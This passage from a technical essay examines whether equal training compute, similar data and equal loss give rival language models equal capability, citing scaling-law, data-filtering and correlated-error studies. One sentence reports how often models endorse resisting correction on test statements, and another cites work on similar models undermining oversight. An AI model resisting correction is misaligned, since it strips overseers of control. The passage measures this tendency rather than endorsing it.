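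DeepSeek disclosed enough about a similar step for Epoch AI to estimate its compute. DeepSeek turned DeepSeek-V3's pretrained model into R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. The model attempted problems with checkable answers, mainly in mathematics and code, and DeepSeek reinforced the attempts that succeeded. Epoch AI estimates 8,000 training steps, about 65,000 attempts per step and 4,000 tokens per attempt. That is about two trillion tokens and 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP, a fifth of the pretraining compute. Epoch AI guessed the number of attempts from DeepSeek's earlier work, and the true compute could be half as much.

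Over those steps the model's score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for school students, rose from 10% to 71%. The starting score is low partly because a purely pretrained model has had no practice at answering questions. Still, by the fitted equations, using the same fifth for more pretraining would have lowered the loss by at most about 0.005 nats.

Counting all training compute does not give a simple link between compute and capability either. Epoch AI puts the total training compute of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of its speculative figure for OpenAI's o1. Yet o1 scored higher on only six of the 11 benchmarks for which DeepSeek published scores for both models. Epoch AI suspects that o1 was somewhat better overall, because developers tend to publish comparisons that favor their own models. Outsiders also cannot easily tell which model used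 more compute per answer. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens and DeepSeek charged $2.20, but Epoch AI attributes most of that difference to OpenAI's profit margin.

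## What counts as similar data

The argument's third premise is that rival developers train on similar data. Two training sets can be similar in their sources, their filtering, and their mixture, which is the share of each kind of text.

### Sources, filtering and mixture

Most pretraining text comes from the web, usually from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. For *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) collected 200 billion documents from it, or about 240 trillion tokens. Any developer can download the same pages, so rival developers' sources probably overlap a great deal.

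Developers' datasets may overlap much less after filtering. Developers use simple rules to throw out spam and garbled pages, remove duplicates, and often run a classifier, a small model that scores each document, to pick the best of what remains. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) started from 39.1 billion web documents. A standard set of rules would have kept 12.7 billion of them, but the team's looser rules kept 34.2 billion. The *DataComp-LM* team kept only the tenth of its documents that a classifier rated highest. When it kept a fifth and trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on the same number of tokens, the MMLU score fell from 29.2% to 24.2%.

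The best mixture of training data depends on how well the web text is filtered. Li and colleagues trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on two-thirds Common Crawl text and one-third Wikipedia, books, code, scientific papers and posts from Stack Exchange, a mixture based on the training data for Meta's first Llama model. Adding the extra sources raised the average score on 22 tests by 2.2 points when the web text was loosely filtered, but lowered it by 1.2 points when the team used its own well-filtered corpus.

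### What developers disclose

Developers disclose little about their training data. Meta, Mistral and Google let anyone download their Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, but they don't publish the training sets, and Li and colleagues found only coarse descriptions of the data, if any. Companies that keep their models closed disclose even less. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's dataset, and Willison found that the model's early rivals were no more open. Meta and DeepSeek did publish token counts, but these don't show which tokens the companies chose.

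Outsiders cannot directly check the premise of similar data for the models whose capabilities it is meant to explain. They can find out how much a difference in data would matter and look for signs of similar data in the models' behaviour.

### Same compute, different data

Betker claimed that the dataset alone determines what a model becomes. If so, models trained with equal compute on different corpora should differ. Several teams have tested this by keeping the model size, number of tokens and training settings the same and changing only the text.

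Li and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on about 280 billion tokens each, or 1.1 × 10²² FLOP. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu, a public corpus of educational web pages, scored 37.3% on MMLU, and the one trained on the team's own corpus, DCLM-Baseline, scored 50.8%. A model trained on DCLM-Baseline with half the tokens, and so half the compute, scored 38.3%, still above the FineWeb-Edu model. Leaked test questions probably don't explain the gap, because the DCLM-Baseline score did not fall when the team removed the overlaps it could find and retrained.

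In *Nemotron-CC* (2024), Su, Kong and colleagues ran a similar comparison at NVIDIA with larger models. They varied only the web text, which made up 73% of the data, and kept the code, books, papers and other specialised text the same in every run. The CuraWeb team compared its corpus with four others, and *FLUX* (2026) describes a smaller comparison of three corpora. The table gives the lowest and highest scores in each experiment.

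| Experiment | Parameters | Tokens | Corpora | MMLU (%) | Average over several tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DataComp-LM* | 7 billion | 280 billion | 2 | 37.3 to 50.8 | 41.9 to 48.9 |
| Su and colleagues | 8 billion | 1 trillion | 5 | 42.4 to 59.0 | 53.2 to 60.1 |
| *FLUX* | 3 billion | 60 billion | 3 | 29.9 to 32.1 | 48.8 to 51.9 |
| *CuraWeb* | 3 billion | 200 billion | 5 | 28.0 to 47.2 | 44.3 to 48.1 |

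The averages cover different sets of tests, and *DataComp-LM* rescales its own so that guessing scores zero, so only the ranges within a row are comparable. In each experiment, the team's own corpus scored highest. But NVIDIA and Meituan, the company behind CuraWeb, had no stake in DCLM-Baseline or FineWeb-Edu. DCLM-Baseline beat FineWeb-Edu on MMLU by 10.5 points in NVIDIA's experiment and 11.1 in Meituan's, compared with 13.5 in the original.

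The average scores vary much less than the MMLU scores do. In Meituan's experiment, the FineWeb-Edu model came last on MMLU by eight points but first on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. Different data mostly gave models different strengths, so equal compute predicted the average score fairly closely but predicted the score on a particular test very poorly.

Some of the smaller gaps are probably noise. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models of up to a billion parameters, using 25 corpora, 14 sizes and three random seeds, which set the initial weights and the order of the data. At the largest size, the scores of runs that differed only in their seed had standard deviations of up to two points. That is as large as the whole range on MMLU in *FLUX*, but far too small to explain gaps of 10 or 19 points.

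The ranking of corpora usually holds as models grow. Magnusson and colleagues found that comparing two corpora on models with 150 million parameters identified the better one for billion-parameter models about 80% of the time, although the curves for different corpora often crossed. CuraWeb led DCLM-Baseline by 1.8 points on average at 200 billion tokens and by about the same at a trillion.

Strict filters leave too little text for a frontier run, a problem these experiments mostly avoid. Su and colleagues estimate that FineWeb-Edu has about 0.2 trillion distinct tokens and DCLM-Baseline about one trillion. A run of 15 trillion tokens would have to repeat either dataset many times, and returns diminish after about four passes. A developer at that scale has to loosen its filters or find more text. This may push rivals towards similar data, since they would all be keeping more of the same archive.

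The closest thing to a test between companies is also NVIDIA's. It trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, about half of them from Nemotron-CC, and compared it with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which is the same size and was trained on the same number of tokens. NVIDIA's model scored 70.3% on MMLU and Meta's scored 65.3%, but their averages over ten benchmarks were 64.7% and 64.2%. The companies' training methods surely differed too, so data may not explain the whole five-point gap on MMLU.

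### Gaps that close with scale and gaps that don't

More compute might also make up for differences in data. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained 255 models of one architecture at matched budgets of 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP. They trained 85 on each of three corpora: DCLM-Baseline, Nemotron-CC, and Common Pile, which contains only public-domain and openly licensed text. They then compared each model's loss on one kind of test text with its loss on a baseline kind, and fitted the ratio *G* to a power of compute *F*:

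G(F) = γF^Δβ

Here *γ* describes the initial gap and Δβ describes how it changes as compute grows. If the model starts out worse on the first kind of text, the gap closes when Δβ is negative and widens when it is positive.

On MMLU, the gaps between academic subjects narrowed as compute increased. With 10¹⁸ FLOP, models trained on Common Pile did 29% worse in the humanities than in science and mathematics, and models trained on Nemotron-CC or DCLM-Baseline did 21% worse. With 10²⁰ FLOP, the gap was under 5% for Common Pile and 4% for Nemotron-CC, but still 12% for DCLM-Baseline. Held and colleagues attribute the differences between corpora to how much legal and philosophical writing each contains.

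As compute grew, the models' loss on Canadian English writing moved closer to their loss on American writing. The gap between Singaporean and American writing stayed about the same, while Nigerian and Sri Lankan writing fell further behind by 0.3% to 0.9% for each tenfold increase in compute. Across ten countries, this trend had a correlation of 0.82 to 0.84 with the size of the English-speaking online population. Enlarging the model changed these gaps, but training a model of fixed size on more tokens did not. Two developers using the same data and the same FLOP could therefore get different gaps if one trained a larger model.

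The team also measured how likely the models were to endorse risky behaviour in statements that Anthropic wrote for testing. Endorsement of resisting correction fell by 0.39 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute for models trained on Nemotron-CC, but by only 0.03 for those trained on Common Pile.

These results partly support the argument for parity. If gaps in academic knowledge fade with compute whatever the corpus, rivals with different data may still get similar scores on academic tests, which were the usual evidence that they had caught up with GPT-4. But the largest compute budget tested was about 200,000 times smaller than the estimate for GPT-4. The gaps are also between subjects within each model, so a model could be equally good at law and physics and still be worse at both than a rival.

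### Models that make the same mistakes

Researchers can check indirectly whether two models were trained on similar data by seeing whether they give the same wrong answers. Two models that each score 50% could miss entirely different questions. If they miss the same ones and choose the same wrong options, they may have learned from similar text.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, whose questions have more options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. After adjusting for accuracy, pairs from the same company agreed more often, by 2.2 percentage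 points on HELM and 6.6 on Hugging Face. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when different companies had made them.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the team subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

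κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

*c_obs* is the probability that the two models give the same answer, and *c_exp* is the probability that two unrelated models of the same accuracy would do so. A value of zero means the models are no more alike than unrelated ones. The value rose as models became more capable.

Which company built a frontier model seems to have hardly any effect on which errors it makes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a test in which models picked the better of two answers. The errors of frontier models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. The correlation between a frontier model and an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) was only 0.07. We would expect this if the leading companies used similar data and methods, but the experiment did not identify the cause.

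### Other explanations for shared mistakes

Flawed questions could produce much of this pattern. If a benchmark's answer key is wrong, good models will all give the right answer and all be marked wrong. Suppose that 5% of the keys in a four-option test are wrong and that every model gets the true answer on those questions. Suppose also that models otherwise err independently. Two models that score 60% would then agree on 52% of the questions that both get "wrong". Two that score 90% would agree on 97%, because the faulty questions make up nearly all of their shared errors. More accurate models would therefore appear more similar even if their training data had nothing in common.

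*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a statistical method for finding benchmark questions with faulty answer labels. Of the questions it flagged, 81% had a wrong or subjective label, compared with 3% of the rest. One leading model agreed with the wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers, which might mean that the test was in its training data. The benchmarks therefore marked most models down on the same questions, even though their answers were probably right.

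Tempting wrong options have a similar effect. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, often because one option was attractive. Random guessing is therefore too weak a baseline for judging agreement. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) uses a stricter baseline that accounts for each model's habits in choosing wrong options. On 46 difficult science questions, GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude models still shared some confident mistakes, but too few for a firm conclusion.

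Events settle forecasting questions, so there is no answer key that could be wrong. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 such questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters in earlier research. Faulty answer keys are therefore unlikely to explain all the errors that models share. However, a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, and the human figures come from different questions.

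Similar methods could also make models alike. Kim and colleagues found that, on the Hugging Face leaderboard, models with the same architecture agreed on wrong answers 7.6 points more often. But many models there are modified versions of the same few pretrained models, so they also share training data. Similar methods aren't enough by themselves, since the same recipe gave MMLU scores 19 points apart on different corpora in Meituan's experiment. Researchers could separate the effects of methods and data by comparing the wrong answers of models from *DataDecide* that share a recipe but not a corpus.

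Finally, companies may have similar data because they train on one another's outputs. Epoch AI considered this as a way for followers to save compute, but it also makes their data more like the leader's. Other companies' models also influence public web corpora. NVIDIA used a Mistral model to help score documents for Nemotron-CC, and a smaller Mistral model to rewrite web pages into more than 1.8 trillion tokens. Meituan trained its quality filter on GPT-4o's ratings of 500,000 documents. Filtering passes on only the other model's judgments of document quality, but rewriting can also pass on its errors.

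Shared mistakes can reveal an undisclosed link between companies' models. In the HELM data, a Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and on those they gave the same answer 99.87% of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two. Neither errors in the answer key nor independent training on the same web pages is likely to explain so many identical mistakes. If a company catches up by copying a leader's model or its outputs, its data will be similar to the leader's, but its score will be weak evidence of how much compute it used.

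## Whether equal loss means equal capability

The last premise of the argument is that models with equal loss have equal capability. To test it, a researcher needs models from different developers with the same loss, but equal loss is surprisingly hard to establish.

### Putting two losses on one scale

Loss per token depends on the tokenizer, so two equally good models could have losses of 2.0 and 2.5 nats per token if the first used tokens averaging four bytes and the second used tokens averaging five. (An ordinary English character takes one byte.) Dividing the total loss over a text by its number of bytes or characters corrects for this, and dividing again by 0.693 converts nats to bits. Both models then have a loss of 0.72 bits per byte.

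A program can use a language model to compress text by giving short codes to likely tokens. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* that the best possible code takes as many bits as the model's total loss on the text.

Loss also depends on which text the model has to predict. *LLMs on the Line* reports losses for a 417-million-parameter model trained once on FineWeb-Edu and once on C4, a large set of English web pages. On text from C4, the model trained on C4 had a loss of 3.17 and the other about 3.65. On text from FineWeb-Edu, the model trained on C4 had a loss of 3.29 and the other 2.90. Outsiders therefore cannot compare the losses of two developers who each test on their own held-out data.

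Researchers can solve much of this by testing every model on the same text, preferably text too new for any of them to have trained on. Huang and colleagues also limited every model to 1,900 tokens of context, since a model given more of the preceding text predicts the next token better.

But the models have to be available. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues had to read the losses of Meta's first Llama models off charts in Meta's paper, and the Llama 2 paper had no such charts. Anyone who can download a model can calculate its loss, but outsiders usually can't get the probability of every token from a closed model. Companies also sell models that have had further training and no longer predict arbitrary text well. Huang and colleagues therefore tested only base models, meaning models as they are at the end of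 pretraining. So almost all the evidence about the fourth premise comes from open models, most of them much smaller than GPT-4.

Even when models are tested on the same text, the choice of text can change whether equal loss appears to mean equal capability. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, compared two groups of models that Gadre and colleagues had trained, one on C4 and one on RedPajama, a public mixture that includes program code. They plotted loss against scores on HellaSwag, which tests choosing the most likely continuation of an everyday scene. With C4 as the test text, both groups lay on the same curve. With text in 100 programming languages, the C4 models appeared to do much better on HellaSwag, even with a worse loss. On CoQA, which asks questions about a passage, the RedPajama models looked better when C4 was the test text, and the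 C4 models looked better when the programming text was used. Two laboratories' models could therefore have equal loss on one reasonable test text and unequal loss on another.

### The evidence for a stable relation

Du and colleagues, at Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters. They kept the corpus, tokenizer and architecture fixed, and tested the models on 12 tasks in English and Chinese. For the three largest runs, they saved a copy of the model about every 43 billion tokens of training. When they plotted scores against loss, models of different sizes fell on the same curve. A small model trained for a long time did as well as a larger one trained briefly if both had reached the same loss.

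The Llama models mostly followed the same pattern, but early in training the 65-billion-parameter model did worse than smaller ones at the same loss. Du and colleagues suspect that Meta had smoothed the curves in its charts.

Gadre and colleagues fitted an equation to this relation. If Err is the share of questions a model gets wrong, averaged over many tasks, then

Err = a − b·e^(−cL)

where *L* is the loss and *a*, *b* and *c* are positive numbers fitted to models trained on one corpus. As the loss falls, e^(−cL) grows and the error falls. Each further cut in loss removes slightly more error than the last. Using runs that took a twentieth of the compute, they predicted the average error of a 6.9-billion-parameter model to within 0.05% of its true value. The fit was fragile, though. When they left out the largest model used to make it, the prediction was off by 10.64%.

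Both teams held the corpus fixed, but rival developers train on different corpora. Huang and colleagues studied 31 public models that differed in tokenizer, architecture and training data. Nineteen were general-purpose models from seven organisations, including Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek, and the rest specialised in code or mathematics. The team measured each model's loss in bits per character on recent text, using 131 million characters from Common Crawl, 98 million from GitHub and 101 million from mathematics papers. It then compared the losses with scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics.

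The average score had a correlation of −0.93 with the average loss, where −1 would mean that every model lay exactly on a straight line. Within each of the three subject areas, the correlation was about −0.95. This is the best evidence that the relation between loss and capability holds across companies. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) reports that for code the relation is logarithmic rather than linear. This changes how much a small gap in loss affects the score, but on either curve two models with the same loss would have the same score.

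The correlation is less helpful for comparing models of similar quality. The general-purpose models ranged from 6 billion to 72 billion parameters, a range wide enough that almost any sensible measure of quality would correlate with scores. Their scores differed from the fitted line by 3.1 points on average. If these errors are independent, two models with equal loss would typically score about 4.4 points apart, twice the gap between GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 on MMLU.

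The relation also depended on the text suiting the task. It became much weaker when Huang and colleagues used web text to predict mathematics scores, or code to predict general knowledge. They left Alibaba's Qwen models out of the mathematics fit because the models had probably seen some of the test questions in training. DeepSeek's coding models scored consistently above the fitted line on two coding tests, perhaps because their training data included similar tasks. So calling the relation a universal principle, as Huang and colleagues do, overstates the result.

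### The shifted power law

To see which differences between developers matter, the Tübingen team changed one ingredient at a time. It used an equation from Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, who had trained 528 models of a single architecture on six corpora:

L_task = K·(L_text − E_text)^κ + E_task

*L_text* is a model's loss on ordinary text. *L_task* is its loss on the correct answers to a task's questions, which changes more smoothly than the share of questions the model gets right. *E_text* and *E_task* are the floors of these two losses, and they depend on the training corpus. *K* and κ are fitted numbers. The equation is a power law between the two reducible losses, the amounts by which the losses exceed their floors.

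When κ is 1, the relation is a straight line. Brandfonbrener and colleagues often found κ below 1 on downstream tasks, which means that the curve gets steeper as the loss on text approaches its floor. A small gap in text loss near the floor therefore corresponds to a larger difference on the downstream task than the same gap further up.

If reducible loss on text falls as C^(−γ), where C is compute, this relation implies that reducible loss on the task falls as C^(−κγ). With Hoffmann and colleagues' published γ of 0.154, five times the compute cuts reducible task loss by 22% if κ is 1 and by 12% if κ is 0.5. So two developers who train on the same corpus should have fairly similar task losses even if one uses several times the other's compute.

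The Tübingen team fitted such curves to more than 6,000 checkpoints. Model size, context length and optimiser settings made almost no difference to the curve. The tokenizer made only a minor difference once the team measured loss in bits per byte. Architecture also mattered little, even between Llama, which is a Transformer, and Mamba, which carries information along a text by a quite different mechanism. But changing the pretraining data moved the curve a long way, and even removing duplicate documents from the Pile corpus moved it slightly.

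The table shows the team's results for models of about 420 million parameters trained on roughly 8 billion tokens. The first loss column is the average over five collections of general text, and the second is the average over five tasks. The last two columns show two of those tasks individually. "Open Pile" is the Pile without copyrighted material.

| Model and corpus | Text loss | Task loss | MMLU loss | HellaSwag loss |
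|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 | 3.02 |
| Mamba, FineWeb-Edu | 3.63 | 3.88 | 2.14 | 3.01 |
| Llama, C4 | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 | 2.95 |
| Mamba, C4 | 3.61 | 4.75 | 5.04 | 2.94 |
| Llama, open Pile | 3.41 | 4.68 | 4.46 | 3.26 |
| Mamba, open Pile | 3.41 | 4.70 | 4.51 | 3.23 |

The Llama model trained on FineWeb-Edu and the one trained on C4 have the same loss on text but very different losses on MMLU, and the C4 model is slightly better on HellaSwag. The models trained on the open Pile have the lowest loss on text, but a higher average task loss than the models trained on FineWeb-Edu. So when models are trained on different corpora, lower text loss may not mean lower task loss. Within a corpus, swapping Llama for Mamba changes the average task loss by at most 0.16, while keeping Llama and swapping FineWeb-Edu for C4 changes it by 0.74.

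These models are tiny, and differences between corpora may shrink with scale, as Held and colleagues found for some academic subjects. The experiment still shows that the fourth premise fails when the data differ enough, but holds despite most other differences between laboratories.

In a 2026 paper on small-scale experiments, Lourie and colleagues gave the name "perplexity-capability correspondence" to the claim that models with the same perplexity have the same capabilities, as long as their pretraining data are the same. Perplexity is e^L, where L is the loss, so equal perplexity means equal loss. They tested the claim on models with two arrangements of normalisation layers, and on several easy tasks the models followed the same trend regardless of arrangement. They state that changing the data breaks the correspondence.

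The parity argument's third premise assumes only similar data, but equal loss is known to mean roughly equal scores only when the data is the same. It is still unclear how much two corpora can differ before this stops holding, though the shift caused by removing duplicates suggests that even modest differences have some effect.

### Irregular tasks

The regular curves that Gadre and colleagues found come from averages over 17 tasks, chosen from 46 because a 154-million-parameter model scored at least 10 points above chance on each. In a 2025 paper, Lourie and colleagues examined all 46 tasks separately. Scores improved predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them (39%), following a nearly straight line after a simple transformation. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped, scattered widely or showed no trend.

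Only some of these patterns weaken the argument. Parity requires equal loss to give equal scores, but scores don't have to rise in a straight line. If a score first falls and then rises as loss improves, two models with the same loss still get the same score. Scattered results are a bigger problem, because models with nearly equal loss then get different scores for reasons that loss doesn't capture.

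Some of the irregularity comes from how the experiments were set up. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that both Gadre and colleagues and Magnusson and colleagues had used, and showed three on which the trends differed. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one experiment but improved steadily in the other, which offered more answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in Magnusson and colleagues' models because their losses covered too narrow a range, but the trend was clearer in Gadre and colleagues' models. The 39% figure is therefore a good reason to check a curve before trusting it, but it isn't an estimate of how often equal loss gives equal capability.

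*Capability Salience Vector* (Ge, Xing and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 50 open models and found that those with the same loss could have different scores on MMLU and on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks. It measured loss per character to remove the effect of tokenizers. The paper's explanation is that average loss counts every token equally, while only some tokens test the skill in question. In a worked solution to a puzzle, for example, a model has to reason to predict the next step but can guess many of the words in between.

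They therefore gave each token a weight *w* and replaced the average loss with

C = −(1/N) Σ w·ln p

where *N* is the number of characters and *p* is the probability the model gave to the token. A small language model with an added scoring layer chose the weights, which the team adjusted until the weighted losses predicted scores as well as possible. On larger models held back for testing, the typical error in predicting MMLU fell from about 15 points with ordinary loss to about 4. On BBH it fell from 24 points to 5. Ordinary loss was slightly better on HellaSwag, the only one of six benchmarks where it won.

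An error of 15 points is far worse than the 3 points Huang and colleagues found, but differences between the studies explain some of the gap. Ge and colleagues included models tuned for conversation, whose loss on ordinary text is hard to interpret. They also measured loss on only 550 examples, whereas Huang and colleagues found that their correlation kept strengthening until they had about 3 million characters. The weights came from fitting scores, mostly of smaller models in the same families, so their success doesn't show that loss would have predicted those scores in advance. It does show that two models with the same average loss can differ in the part of that loss that matters for a given task.

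### Thresholds in loss

Some abilities may appear only when loss falls below a threshold. Du and colleagues tested models on 12 tasks. Scores on eight of them improved from the start, but on the other four, all the models did no better than chance until their loss reached about 2.2. These four were MMLU, a similar set of Chinese exam questions called C-Eval, and the GSM8K school mathematics problems in English and in Chinese. They therefore define an emergent ability as one that models with lower loss have and models with higher loss lack, whereas earlier definitions referred to model size.

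Some researchers think that emergence is an artefact of scoring. Accuracy only counts right answers, so it can hide a model's steady progress until its answer changes. Du and colleagues checked this by also measuring the probability that the models gave to the right option, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in all the options' probabilities. Above the threshold, the right option's probability stayed flat. The Brier score improved, but never beyond 0.75, which is what a model gets by giving each of four options a probability of 25%, so the models were only learning to guess evenly.

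*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) describes a similar effect in a test of models' ability to resume a sequence after an interruption. Larger models learned one form of this ability from fewer training examples, but models of every size learned it at about the same loss. The smallest model was an exception on another measure.

A loss threshold threatens parity if scores jump just below it, because one of two rivals whose losses differ by 0.02 could then have an ability that the other lacks. If scores climb gradually, the two would still score about the same. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes the improvement that Du and colleagues found as sharp and abrupt, but Du and colleagues write that scores climb gradually after the loss falls below 2.2. Their threshold also applies only to their own corpus and tokenizer, so it can't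 show whether any GPT-4-class model was near one.

A small gap in loss can have a large effect on long tasks, even without a threshold. Gadre and colleagues mention a simple formula from earlier work by Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues, in which a model that must produce a sequence of ℓ tokens exactly succeeds with probability e^(−ℓL), where L is its loss per token. If one model's loss on those tokens is lower by 0.02, roughly what the refitted scaling law predicts for five times the compute, it succeeds 1.2 times as often on a 10-token answer and 7.4 times as often on a 100-token answer. Real tasks are less strict, because a model can word an answer in many ways and sometimes correct its own mistakes. Still, the formula shows how models could score about the same on multiple-choice exams but differ more on long pieces of work.

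### What an average hides

Averaging over tasks hides much of this variation. Gadre and colleagues predicted the average error of their 6.9-billion-parameter models and were off by 0.05% to 2.94%, depending on the corpus. Their predictions for four individual tasks were off by 2% to 82%, and were least accurate for HellaSwag on every corpus.

Average scores are easier to predict than scores on single tasks, partly because errors cancel out. If a model's score on each of 17 tasks differs from the prediction by 8 points in a random direction, its average will typically differ by only 8/√17, or about 2 points. Averaging also hides sudden jumps, because if a hundred abilities each appear suddenly but at different losses, the average score rises smoothly. A smooth average is therefore weak evidence that scores on the individual tasks improve smoothly.

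Models that score about the same on some tests can differ widely on others. In results that Ge and colleagues collected for open models, Meta's Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen1.5 with 14 billion scored 69.9% and 69.1% on MMLU, and both scored 63.5% on GSM8K. But Llama 2 was 14 points ahead on BBH, while Qwen1.5 was ahead on C-Eval, with 76.9% to Llama 2's 49.5%.

### Two laboratories with different amounts of code

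Suppose laboratories A and B train models with the same design, compute and number of tokens. Code makes up 10% of A's corpus and 20% of B's, and the rest of their data is alike. Both report the same loss.

If A and B each measured loss on their own mixture, the equality is misleading. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0 on prose and 1.0 on code. If A and B both had this model, A would report 1.9 and B would report 1.8, because B's test contains more code. If B also reports 1.9, its model must be worse by 0.1 on average, which is more than either fitted equation predicts from a tenfold cut in compute at GPT-4's scale.

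If they measure loss on the same ordinary web pages, we would expect almost equal losses. B trained on a ninth fewer tokens of text other than code. Even if training on code did not help a model predict prose, the data term in Hoffmann and colleagues' published equation would rise by only 0.003 nats, a fifth of the effect of halving the compute. B also trained on twice as much code, which would lower the data term for code by 18% if the same exponent applied. The table gives what we would expect from each set of results if the two losses on web text are equal.

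| Source | Coding scores | General scores |
|---|---|---|
| Gadre and colleagues | No common prediction, since each corpus needs its own curve | The same |
| Huang and colleagues | B ahead, in line with its lower loss on GitHub code | Equal, give or take about 3 points |
| *LLMs on the Line* | No match, because the corpora differ | Possibly unequal, in either direction |
| Lourie and colleagues (2025) | Uncertain until someone checks the trend on each test | Close on some tests, but the order could change with the test text |
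| Ge and colleagues | Unequal if the models differ on the tokens that test coding | Unequal on some tests |
| Du and colleagues | No prediction, though B might pass a threshold first | No prediction, since their corpus was fixed |

Brandfonbrener and colleagues give the best reason to expect B to lead at coding. They found that when models were trained on little or no code, loss on code hardly improved even as loss on English kept falling. A's training data includes some code, so the effect would be milder, but more compute would not fully make up for the missing code.

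General scores are harder to predict. I would not put too much weight on a possible shift of the whole curve, because the two corpora here differ much less than C4 and FineWeb-Edu do.

The models share most of their training text, and experiments that varied the corpus at fixed compute mostly changed a model's strengths more than its average score. The models' general scores would probably be within a few points of each other.

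If the laboratories had matched their losses on code instead, A would probably lead on general tests, because its model would have to be better in other ways to predict code as well as B's from half as many examples. The C4 models that Lourie and colleagues replotted in 2025 show the same pattern. They score better on HellaSwag than their loss on code would suggest.

Ge and colleagues ran the closest real experiment. They trained two series of models on the same sources of web text, code and mathematics, mixed in different proportions. With the same compute, the two series scored differently on HellaSwag and BBH. None of the six benchmarks tested coding, so the experiment doesn't show how much the extra code would help B at programming.

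## How well compute predicted capability across developers

Equal loss guarantees equal scores only when the training data is the same, and outsiders can rarely measure the loss of a closed model. Researchers can avoid both problems by comparing training compute directly with task scores. If the argument for parity is right, models from developers who used the same compute should score about the same.

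### Three models of one size

In 2022 three well-known models had almost the same number of parameters. OpenAI's GPT-3 and Meta's OPT each had 175 billion, and BLOOM, from the BigScience research collaboration, had 176 billion. Under the rule C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, their nominal training compute was therefore roughly proportional to their token counts.

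That year *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, by Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, reported results for 30 models from 12 organisations on the same tests under the same conditions. These results became the HELM leaderboard. Before this, people had little basis for comparing developers, because the average model had been run on fewer than a fifth of HELM's core tests. The original papers on Google's T5 and on a model from Anthropic had no tests in common.

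*Language Models are Changing AI* (Bommasani, Liang and Lee, 2022) listed the weakness of open models among its five main findings. OPT, BLOOM and a 130-billion-parameter model from Tsinghua University trailed a later, improved version of GPT-3, a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia, and Anthropic's model, which had only 52 billion parameters. Because its model was so much smaller, Anthropic would have needed to train on more than three times as many tokens to use as much compute as OPT.

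Some of the gap came from what developers did after pretraining. Bommasani and colleagues credit instruction tuning, which trains a model further on human feedback, with letting Anthropic's model compete with one ten times its size. The improved GPT-3 also had this training, so the comparison doesn't show how well OpenAI, Meta and BigScience used their pretraining compute. Among models from the same developer, the larger ones still did better.

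### What ten times the compute is worth

A single curve can still predict scores across developers reasonably well. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) covers 36 models with 11 architectures, whose compute spanned five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI used a scaling law to calculate each model's loss from its size and number of training tokens. It then calculated how much compute a compute-optimal run would need to reach that loss, which corrects for a poor split of compute between size and tokens, like Gopher's. It fitted an S-shaped curve relating this adjusted compute to MMLU or BIG-Bench scores.

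To test the curve, Epoch AI hid the models with the lowest loss and predicted their scores from the rest. Predictions one order of magnitude ahead missed by 6 percentage points on average. Individual tasks were much harder to predict. The error was under 10% for more than half of them, but a few predictions were far off.

An error of 6 points is large compared with the effect of compute. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, found that above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenfold increase in compute was associated with a gain of about 12 points on GPQA Diamond. Below that level, most models did little better than guessing. On MATH Level 5, a set of difficult competition problems, the gain was about 17 points, with much more noise. If accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, doubling compute corresponds to a gain of about 3.6 points on GPQA Diamond and 5.1 on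 MATH Level 5.

These gains mean that compute must be closer to equal to predict similar benchmark scores than to predict similar loss. At GPT-4's scale, a fivefold difference in compute hardly changes the loss, but by Denain's trend it corresponds to about 8 points on GPQA Diamond. Developers whose compute differs that much should have visibly different scores unless something else makes up for it.

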